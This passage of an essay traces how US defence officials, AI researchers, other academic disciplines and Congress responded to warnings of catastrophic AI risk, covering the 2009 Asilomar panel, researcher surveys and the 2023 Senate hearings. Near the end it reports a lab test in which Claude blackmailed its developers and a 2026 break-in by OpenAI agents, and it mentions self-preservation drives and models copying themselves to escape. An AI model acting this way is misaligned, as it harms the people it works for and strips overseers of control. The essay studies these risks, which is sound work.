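At a summit in September 2026, the governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. President Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said both leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military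 decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement included this agreement.

Even if both sides meant it, "involved" is a weak word, because it covers an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets. Nobody has proposed a way for either government to inspect the other's military software, and without one, a state that fears being left behind has little reason to rely on the promise. The incident channel may be more useful, because each side can find out whether the other uses it.

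### Which explanation fits which years

The 2012 directive fits the mandate view best. Disbelief is the better explanation in 2017, at least for JASON, whose reasons had nothing to do with any rival. Allen and Chan show that not everyone shared this disbelief, but there is no sign that defence leaders accepted their view and then decided to race anyway.

Between 2018 and 2022, rivalry and disbelief reinforced each other. Defence officials had a strong reason to build military AI and, as far as they could see, no strong reason to fear AGI. Rivalry may also have made them less curious about the risks, since Pentagon staff were unlikely to be promoted for finding reasons to slow down. But Sears's theory doesn't fit this period well, because it requires fear of a rival to outweigh fear of the technology, and officials had little fear of the technology.

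There is good evidence for the rivalry view only in 2026. By then the law required the Pentagon's most senior officers to address AGI, some officials put the chance of losing control at 10 percent or more, and the department's strategy explicitly ranked speed above alignment. The mandate view still explains why the Pentagon kept describing the problem as one of reliability, command and adversaries.

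The committee's report could change this judgement. If it treats loss of control as likely but still recommends moving as fast as possible because of China, it will be the clearest example yet of rivalry outweighing the warning. Disbelief will have lasted longer than the law suggests if the report treats the danger as remote. However, only the unclassified part has to be public, and the frankest discussion may be in a classified annex.

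### What rivalry paid for

Rivalry also brought money and attention to problems that safety researchers care about. In September 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced more than $2 billion for AI, partly to make systems more reliable, secure and easier to explain. JASON had asked for this kind of work. The sum was far larger than the roughly $9 million spent worldwide on AI safety in 2017, though most of DARPA's money went to other aims.

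Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a government can protect everyone while trying to protect only itself. If it makes AI companies stop their models from helping to create biological weapons, people in other countries are safer too. If it makes the companies guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) against Chinese spies, the weights also become harder for terrorists to steal. They point out that states gave up biological weapons for national security reasons before negotiating the treaty, so the case Sears used for his theory also supports theirs.

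This works best for misuse, where the danger comes from people a government already wants to stop. It works less well for loss of control, because securing a model's weights guards against theft but does little about a system that its owners run inside their own military networks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also accept that national framing could make states less cautious, and that in an extreme case a country might attack a rival's data centres to stop it from pulling ahead.

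Rivalry probably helped get AGI into defence law, because a bill about the survival of humanity would have had a harder time in the armed services committees than one that also mentioned China. But rivalry also influenced what Congress asked for. The steering committee has to examine adversaries' pursuit of AGI, but nothing in the law requires it to consider whether the United States and China would both be safer if neither built it.

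## Academic disciplines: disbelief or silence?

JASON dismissed AGI in 2017 after briefings that came largely from academics. Other official bodies also relied on scholars to tell them which dangers were real, and before 2023 few warned them that AI could be catastrophic. Scholars may have rejected the argument, never come across it, or accepted it and kept quiet. AI research has the best evidence for deciding between these explanations, because leaders in the field once met to discuss the question and researchers have answered surveys about it for decades.

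### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the chairs. They were prominent researchers such as Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng. Ng later dismissed the danger in public. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky was on the panel.

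After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), describes the work of three subgroups.

The subgroup on pace, concerns and control reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Panellists were sceptical about both an explosion and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". But they also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely it was.

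The subgroup on shorter-term challenges discussed privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and systems that could explain their reasoning. It also considered criminals and hostile governments using AI to make computer viruses that learn about their victims. The chairs knew of no such attack but reported a shared view that researchers should work on defences before there was evidence of one. The subgroup on ethical and legal issues asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did something costly and unforeseen, and how people would react to machines that appeared to have feelings.

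Horvitz and Selman said they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and partly for its symbolism. They thought the only resemblance to the 1975 meeting of biologists was that scientists were taking responsibility for their work. The biologists had urgently needed to deal with a new ability to alter genes, and had already paused some experiments. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers often found the pace disappointing.

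The panel is good evidence of disbelief, because its members were senior enough to speak freely and had looked at the argument before rejecting it. But they did not test it very hard. The interim report recommends explaining why scientists were comfortable, yet gives little reason beyond the slow pace of progress. The panel was also inconsistent about evidence. It wanted research on criminal misuse before anyone had seen a case, but it mainly reassured the public about loss of control.

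### A change of mood, and a second reassurance

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk he gave about five years later, Selman said that "a good fraction of AI researchers" had changed their minds. He recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside the field and had struck panellists as alarmist. Since then progress had sped up, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. For decades, researchers had written programs that could plan and reason but needed somebody else to describe the world to them. Deep learning could now supply that description, so many of the old techniques became useful at once. Selman acknowledged that the field had not predicted this.

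His account supports the view that institutions were waiting for evidence, since opinion changed when the technology advanced. It also shows that the evidence came with little warning. Slow progress had reassured the panel for only about five years.

Selman thought AI researchers would find it harder to agree on precautions than the biologists had. The 1975 experiments posed an immediate danger to laboratory staff and the public, and physical containment greatly reduced it. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but could hardly restrict face recognition or the methods behind self-driving cars. He preferred building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on what they do or a separate AI that monitors them.

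Horvitz endowed Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to review the field every few years for a century. Peter Stone, another member of the 2009 panel, chaired its first study group. In September 2016 the group reported on how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, health care and policing. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own or was likely to do so soon.

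The word "imminent" makes that a modest claim, and the 2030 horizon left out most of what Bostrom and others feared. The British risk register had a similar time limit and could not give a high score to a danger more than two years away. The report did not argue that superintelligence would be safe, but an official who wanted reassurance could easily have read it that way.

Of the panel's members, Oren Etzioni remained a public sceptic, while Sheila McIlraith joined Hinton, Bengio and others in writing a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks.

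### What researchers said when surveyors asked

Some computer scientists were already uneasy in the 1970s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie described in 1973. Asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". At least some of the field had therefore met the idea decades before the Asilomar panel.

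Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013 and first published the results in 2014. They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was an even chance by 2040. They also asked respondents to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad ("existential catastrophe"). On average, respondents gave the worst outcome 18 percent.

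That average depends heavily on who answered. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people who had attended conferences that the survey's researchers had organised or hosted. Attendees of the AGI meetings gave the worst outcome an average probability of 24 percent, compared with 8 percent among the field's most-cited authors and 6 percent among members of a Greek AI association.

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. The first, in 2016, surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with the first. It also cites a separate 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others that used similar wording.

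| Year | People invited | Replies | Response rate | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Four groups, two from the surveyors' own conferences | 170 | 31% | 18% (mean) |
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 5% (median) |
| 2019 | Authors at two conferences | 524 | 20% | 2% (median) |
| 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 | 17% | 5% (median), 14% (mean) |
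| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | 15% | 5% (median), 9% (mean) |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. The median did not move between 2016 and 2023, despite the release of ChatGPT. But expectations about timing changed sharply. In 2022 the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. Support for giving AI safety research a higher priority rose mostly earlier, from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022, and reached 70 percent in 2023.

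Newer surveys point in different directions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) drew on 4,260 usable replies collected in the summer of 2024. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use, the most common answer. AI Impacts also surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024, and summed up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023 only 35 percent had told Grace and colleagues that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differed, so the comparison is only a rough sign of a shift.

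### How wording changes the answer

O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a correction to the attention existential risk receives, but it does not contradict a median estimate of 5 percent. Someone who thinks there is a one in twenty chance of extinction may still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. Another 4 percent of their respondents named alignment and control, which a different team might have counted as existential risk.

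In 2016 Etzioni asked AAAI fellows when superintelligence would arrive. Two thirds of the 80 who answered said it would take more than 25 years, and a quarter said never. He published the results under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, although he had not asked them whether it would be dangerous.

Grace's surveys contain clear signs that respondents were guessing. In 2023, 47 percent of one random group put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more. In another group, 51 percent gave a chance of 10 percent or more that this would happen because people could not control AI, even though that is only one way it could happen and so cannot be more likely. Respondents also expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, although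 the two events are nearly the same. Such numbers deserve little weight as forecasts, as Grace and colleagues say themselves.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because the method treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. This objection is a good reason not to base policy on the 5 percent figure. It matters less for whether researchers had dismissed the danger, since anyone who had would presumably have answered zero.

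### Who answers

People who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. In an extreme example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of Grace's extinction question to an audience at Harvard. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers. Results can also be biased if sceptics refuse to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". They pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, but only three did, too few to show how the others would have answered.

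Thomas Dietterich, who had sat on the 2009 panel, declined to take Grace's 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at Hugging Face, pointed out that Grace's team had not invited authors from the main AI ethics conferences. Critics also noted that funders linked to effective altruism had paid for the survey.

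Grace answers such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, respondents received $50, and 95 percent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 percent. They had no obvious reason to use the survey to warn people.

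That makes a large bias less likely, but 85 percent of the people invited did not take part, so the safest use of the survey is to count only those who did. About 58 percent of the 2,704 people who answered the question, or nearly 1,600 researchers with papers in leading venues, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. Even if everyone who did not take part thought the danger was imaginary, about 8 percent of those invited would still have taken it seriously. The survey therefore disproves the claim that only outsiders were worried, whatever the true median is.

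### Had they met the argument?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how well researchers knew the ideas behind the warnings. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a machine learning conference, and 111 responded. One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the usual name for Omohundro's point about shared sub-goals such as self-preservation. About 63 percent of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. A third said the same of the alignment problem.

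People who knew these ideas better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, and Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. But the correlation for instrumental convergence was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried read more about the subject. And some respondents may have known the idea without knowing the term, since about half agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

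Field also gave respondents a short text to read, such as an extract from Joy's 2000 essay or from Stuart Russell's writing on alignment. Their opinions hardly changed. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, a clear explanation from a leading expert should have made more difference, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test and only 87 people got that far.

### Private answers and public silence

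For years, the median researcher gave AI a small but serious chance of ending in disaster, but few researchers said so in public. Other answers in the 2023 survey offer a simpler explanation for this silence than preference falsification, which it resembles. David Krueger's account of his years in Montreal does show that speaking up could be unpleasant.

About 54 percent of respondents called the alignment problem, as Russell describes it, very important or among the most important in the field, but most did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. And 55 percent thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Researchers who held all these views, and so saw the danger as real but outside their own subject and badly explained by the people discussing it, would not start a campaign even if it were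 safe to do so.

They also doubted one step in the argument, that AI systems would seek power. Grace's team asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043, and power-seeking was the only one that the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

The gap between surveys and public statements therefore shows that silence did not always mean disbelief, although the Asilomar panel's talk of scientists' "overall comfort" had implied that it did. The gap does not show that researchers were hiding a conviction, and many had probably never formed one, since only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. An answer of 5 percent on an anonymous form could be a quick guess, which they had no need to conceal.

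There may have been more concealment in industry by 2026. When Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, he wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private (his post is reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). He is one witness, and he was describing companies rather than universities.

### Philosophy: early but marginal

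Philosophers were the first scholars outside AI to debate the argument at length. Bostrom's 2002 paper appeared in a small online journal. In 2010 David Chalmers, one of the best-known living philosophers of mind, published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which later printed more than twenty replies.

Chalmers broke Good's idea into three premises that critics could attack one at a time. The first is that people will build human-level AI. The second is that if they do, they will soon afterwards build AI that is better than any human, because most methods for making something can be improved. The third is that AI of that kind will soon design systems far more capable than itself. He concluded that this would happen within centuries unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevented it. He also considered testing AI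 inside a sealed simulation, but saw that learning anything useful from the AI would break the seal.

Philosophy suited the subject because philosophers often reason about cases that nobody has observed. Yet Chalmers remarked that academics had mostly ignored the idea, leaving it to internet forums and popular books, and had perhaps resisted it because it was so speculative. By then he had little to fear from ridicule. That fits the view that others stayed quiet to protect their careers, though one example is not enough to establish it.

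The subject took longer to reach philosophy's leading general journals. In 2024 *Philosophical Studies* published papers on both sides, including Elliott Thornley's analysis of why it is hard to design an agent that accepts being shut down, and David Thorstad's argument that self-improvement would run into diminishing returns as good ideas became harder to find. By then, philosophers who rejected the case for catastrophic AI risk were giving detailed reasons, which they had rarely done before.

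### Economics: the right tools, used late

Economists had less excuse for finding the subject strange. They had models of long-run growth, and since the 1990s they had studied how much to spend to prevent a distant and uncertain climate disaster. In 2009 Martin Weitzman showed that, under some assumptions, a small chance of unlimited loss could outweigh everything else in such a calculation.

William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, asked in a 2015 working paper whether the economy was approaching a singularity, after which computers would make growth accelerate without limit. The *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the paper in 2021. A singularity requires computers to replace other inputs easily, because otherwise scarce inputs such as human labour hold the economy back. If it were close, productivity growth should have been speeding up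 and capital's share of income should have been rising quickly. Nordhaus ran several such tests and concluded that the singularity was not near. He had careful grounds for disbelief, but his tests concerned growth rather than danger and used data from before the recent advances in AI.

Charles Jones of Stanford put extinction into a growth model in "The A.I. Dilemma", a 2023 working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published the next year. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use it for a while and then stop. It should carry on as long as

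growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life,

where the last term is measured in years of average consumption. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, so at first the gain of 10 percent exceeds the cost of 6 percent. As people get richer, life becomes worth more to them compared with further consumption. Under one common assumption about how much people enjoy extra income (logarithmic utility), the two sides become equal after 40 years. Incomes are then about 55 times higher, and society has accepted a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If extra income loses its appeal somewhat faster, the best time to stop is after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent.

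The model turns an argument about values into one that economists can work with, and shows how much depends on a single assumption about taste. But it takes the yearly risk as given, which is the number people disagree about. Economists could have written such a paper in 2005 with the same mathematics, so the delay probably reflects the low standing of the idea and the lack of any AI system that made the question seem worth asking.

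### International relations and law

Scholars of international relations study arms races and deterrence, so military AI fit easily into their existing work. Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne wrote about AI and strategy in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2016, focusing mainly on how AI would change the use of force. Nathan Sears wrote about threats to all of humanity, including AI, in the *Journal of Global Security Studies* in 2021. The discipline's theories usually explain what states do to each other, and a system that escapes everyone's control is neither a state nor a weapon that a state controls. Scholars therefore found it much easier to write about the race to build advanced AI than about losing control of it.

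Lawyers took up AI early, but they began with a question from their own field. In 1992 Lawrence Solum asked in the *North Carolina Law Review* whether an AI could be a legal person. Matthew Scherer's 2016 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* was closer to the warnings about catastrophic risk. He distinguished a local loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI can no longer direct it, from a general one, in which nobody can. He proposed an agency to certify AI systems, with the makers of uncertified systems fully liable for any harm those systems caused.

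Liability law is poorly suited to catastrophes because courts act after the damage, when there may be nobody left to sue or the company responsible may be unable to pay. In a 2024 paper, Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been disasters, so that a company would pay for the risk it had taken while it still had money. The proposal works only if dangerous systems cause small accidents first, and an AI that behaves well until it is powerful would not.

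### AI ethics: rejection by people who knew the argument

Many researchers in AI ethics reject talk of existential risk. They know the arguments for it, because they have debated its advocates for years. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. They argued that an all-purpose system is unsafe by design, because engineers cannot test one without a defined purpose, and recommended building narrow systems instead.

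Some critics reject the extinction framing but favour restraint that many worried people would welcome. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking part in Grace's survey, told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction was a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. The field's methods also steer researchers away from the subject. They usually show that a particular system harms a particular group more than others, a comparison that can't be made for extinction.

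Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh tried to bring the two sides together in the first issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in January 2019. They argued that near-term and long-term problems often overlap, since a system nobody can interpret is a problem in a hospital today and would be a worse one if the system were more powerful.

### What the timing of each discipline suggests

Scholars in most of these disciplines had produced some serious work on the danger before ChatGPT, so not all of them were waiting for evidence. But this early work came from a handful of people, and most of their colleagues joined in only after 2022. Private grants paid for some of the early work, including much of Bostrom's, so it is harder to tell how much interest there was within the disciplines themselves.

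The mandate view explains which part of the problem each discipline chose. Economists wrote about growth, lawyers about liability and scholars of international relations about rivalry. It is less able to explain why some disciplines took up the problem before others. Philosophy came early, as one would expect of a discipline that needs no data, but economics came late even though its tools suited the problem. The best support for the messenger view is Selman's recollection that panellists distrusted warnings from outside the field. The career view has the least direct support in these records. It may explain why few junior researchers chose the subject, but most of the senior scholars who dismissed it appeared sincere.

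### Would a broader definition have helped?

Some scholars think the field of AI safety kept people away by defining itself too narrowly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that tying safety to existential risk excludes researchers who care about safe systems but doubt predictions of catastrophe, and makes them resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found much work on practical problems such as attacks that fool image classifiers. They see this work as a continuation of the safety engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer.

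*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion through philosophy. It proposes that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Work on bias, privacy and terrorism would then all fall within one field, and researchers would compare projects on their merits. It stresses that such boundaries influence who gets funding and whom politicians invite as experts.

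Whether academics were slow depends on how broadly AI safety is defined. Under a broader definition, the 2009 panel was doing AI safety when it recommended research on privacy, and universities were working on the subject long before 2023. A broader definition might also have brought in people like Dietterich, who wanted careful risk analysis but disliked Grace's questions.

But a field can grow while largely neglecting its hardest problem. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers systems that make mistakes when their data are messy. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes research on whether an AI would let people correct it. Their review undercounts that research because it leaves out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where much of it has appeared. The review does show how little of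 the research had reached journals by November 2023.

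## The United States Congress and White House: what moved them?

AI researchers told the White House that they doubted the danger. In June 2016 its science office asked the public for advice on AI, and the AAAI replied that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, published by Yudkowsky's organisation MIRI, reproduces parts of this reply and others. Over the next ten years, American politicians tried ChatGPT, heard warnings from famous scientists, learned that AI agents had broken into a company, and met voters who were worried about AI. These things happened at different times, so their order gives some idea of which ones changed what politicians did.

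### The 2016 White House report

The White House published its conclusions in October 2016 in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The report described the intelligence explosion fairly, including the fear that humans would end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It then advised that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

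The council's first reason was that it expected general AI to be at least decades away, in line with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts. It also recalled earlier predictions that had been too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within 10 years, but it took 40.

The council's second reason was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The council thought the best way to prepare for superintelligence was to deal with AI's existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on more advanced systems and how to manage them.

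This was a sensible argument in 2016, because better computer security and more research would have been useful whether or not the danger was real. But it works only for measures with few drawbacks. A power to shut down AI systems might be essential if the danger were real but would be a serious mistake if it weren't, so the two sets of policies would eventually have to differ.

One of the council's subcommittees, with members from the Defense Department, the CIA and many other agencies, was supposed to watch for milestones showing that AI was getting close to that point. Researchers had suggested three signs that general AI was approaching: a single system that could handle many loosely defined tasks, a single method that replaced several, and learning that carried over from one problem to new ones. By 2023 language models arguably showed all three, at least for work done on a computer.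 Yet senators that year said they had discovered the technology through ChatGPT, not through any warning from the subcommittee.

People who worried about superintelligence were mostly pleased with the report. MIRI called it "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate and recommended long-term research. The institute had reason to be relieved, because some of the advice to the White House had dismissed such worries. The US Chamber of Commerce had written that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of what AI was, and an analyst at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, had said that doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs". Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, was less satisfied. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, he argued that officials had made weak recommendations on openness because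 they did not see how much AI would change the world.

President Obama took much the same position in an interview with *Wired*. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term dangers, but saw "some prudence" in looking for signs of general intelligence. If general intelligence took three to five decades to arrive, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do. He mentioned talking to people like Elon Musk who were concerned about superintelligence, and the council also noted warnings from influential industry leaders. So prominent people had brought the subject to the White House's attention by 2016, but officials decided how much to do about it based on expert opinion about timing.

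### "A year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing"

Catastrophic AI risk hardly came up in Congress between Brad Sherman's 2003 amendment and the release of ChatGPT, and Congress had closed its own technology office long before. On 16 May 2023, a Senate subcommittee held the first of six hearings on AI oversight. Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, said the subcommittee could not have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

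OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, and many of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 already thought an AI catastrophe plausible, but on Hawley's account the Senate was waiting for the public to notice. Senators could also judge ChatGPT for themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the transcript, shows that several had tried it. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of what sounded like his own voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written, then revealed that software had cloned the voice.

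Their other main reason for acting was regret over social media. Senators from both parties repeatedly said that Congress had failed to regulate it in time and must not repeat the mistake. This encouraged them to think of AI as another source of false information, scams and harm to children. They also asked about copyright, local newspapers and elections. By then the pause letter was seven weeks old, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google two weeks earlier.

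With Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sitting in front of him, Blumenthal read out Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", called that his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

Altman answered by talking about jobs. He expected better ones to replace those that AI destroyed, and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Christina Montgomery of IBM talked about retraining workers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, then said that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman replied, without mentioning extinction, that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which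 could happen in many ways.

Blumenthal was not solely to blame for treating the sentence he read as a statement about employment, because the person who wrote it had two chances to explain it and used neither. The exchange fits the mandate view well, because a warning about human survival became a question about the labour market, which senators knew how to discuss.

Some senators took the larger danger more seriously, at least briefly. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms. Altman proposed independent audits, a new agency to license the most capable models, and safety tests, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence, and got Altman and Marcus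 to agree that an agency should issue licences for AI. Montgomery preferred to rely on existing regulators. Altman later explained that he wanted licences because of what AI might become on the way to AGI, rather than what it could do in 2023.

### The industry's part in the hearings

The other five hearings took place over the next 16 months. Rachel Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six, which had 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, by theme. Three ideas kept appearing in the industry's testimony and then in what senators said:

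- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies must lead so that AI reflects American values.

Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help to cure cancer, and admitted that its current systems could not. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that limitation. An Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle. Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

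If Leach is right, the industry helped persuade senators that AI was powerful and that they could do little to slow it down. That would help explain how a senator could believe the warning without trying to prevent the danger.

The study is less convincing on how far the industry dominated the hearings. Leach writes that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented technology companies and counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but the study's list has 21 names. Eight of the 21 are listed only as industry witnesses. Including people listed under both academia and industry, such as Yoshua Bengio, brings the total to 11, and adding former employees, some of whom came to criticise the companies, brings it to 13. Leach also writes that Altman was unwilling to consider rules that would limit AI companies' power, but Altman told Graham that an agency should be able to take away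 a company's licence.

A study of testimony also cannot show where senators got their ideas. Booker might already have thought AI was unstoppable before he met anyone from the industry. Researchers could test this by comparing what the same senators said about AI before and after the hearings, though most had said very little beforehand.

The hearings did not lead to a law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further by setting a reporting rule for AI companies, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

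### Counting the members who took AGI seriously

By 2025 a few members of Congress were talking about loss of control in some detail. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing that June at which Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a government might lose control of its AI and have to deal with it as an independent actor. Neal Dunn, a Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had blackmailed its developers. Dusty Johnson, another Republican, guessed that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Their evidence included laboratory tests, which few members of Congress had mentioned in 2023. But the hearing belonged to a committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, so the danger came up in a discussion about beating China.

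That same week, the Senate was considering a measure to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years. A few days later, it voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

In January 2026 a blogger tried to find out how common concern about catastrophic AI risk was in Congress. For a few hundred dollars, the blogger used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every member's statements about AI. The blogger then used another model, GPT-4o, to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI's risk to humanity, and how far they saw AI as a contest with China, and compared the scores with a standard measure of how liberal or conservative each member was.

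The models found no substantial statements from 151 members, or 28 percent of Congress. Only about 20 members, from both parties, seemed to take AGI seriously. Seven of the 21 members listed were concerned mostly or entirely about losing a race to China. The members most worried about a risk to humanity were mainly Democrats. Members discussed China far more widely, and the most conservative were the most likely to discuss only China.

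The blogger admitted that summarising beliefs was subjective, that politicians change their minds, that the scores were noisy, and that Claude had got at least one quotation slightly wrong. An AI system had also written much of the analysis code. Some entries on the list are weak. One congressman qualified mainly because he had interviewed Yudkowsky on a podcast in 2023, and another because he had called AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, which someone could say without believing in AGI. A count of public statements also misses anyone who was worried but didn't say so publicly.

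Still, the count is useful because it predates the incidents of 2026. It also includes some evidence of what had persuaded the few members who were concerned. Three of the members most concerned about safety had technical training or were getting it. Bill Foster had used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu had a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying machine learning in his seventies. They could judge the argument better than most of their colleagues. But Beyer also cited Hinton as a reason not to ignore the danger, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz relied on the word of experts who had helped create the technology.

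### After the break-in

A week after Hugging Face publicly described the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. It would also require companies to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or stop their systems, and to report serious incidents to the government.

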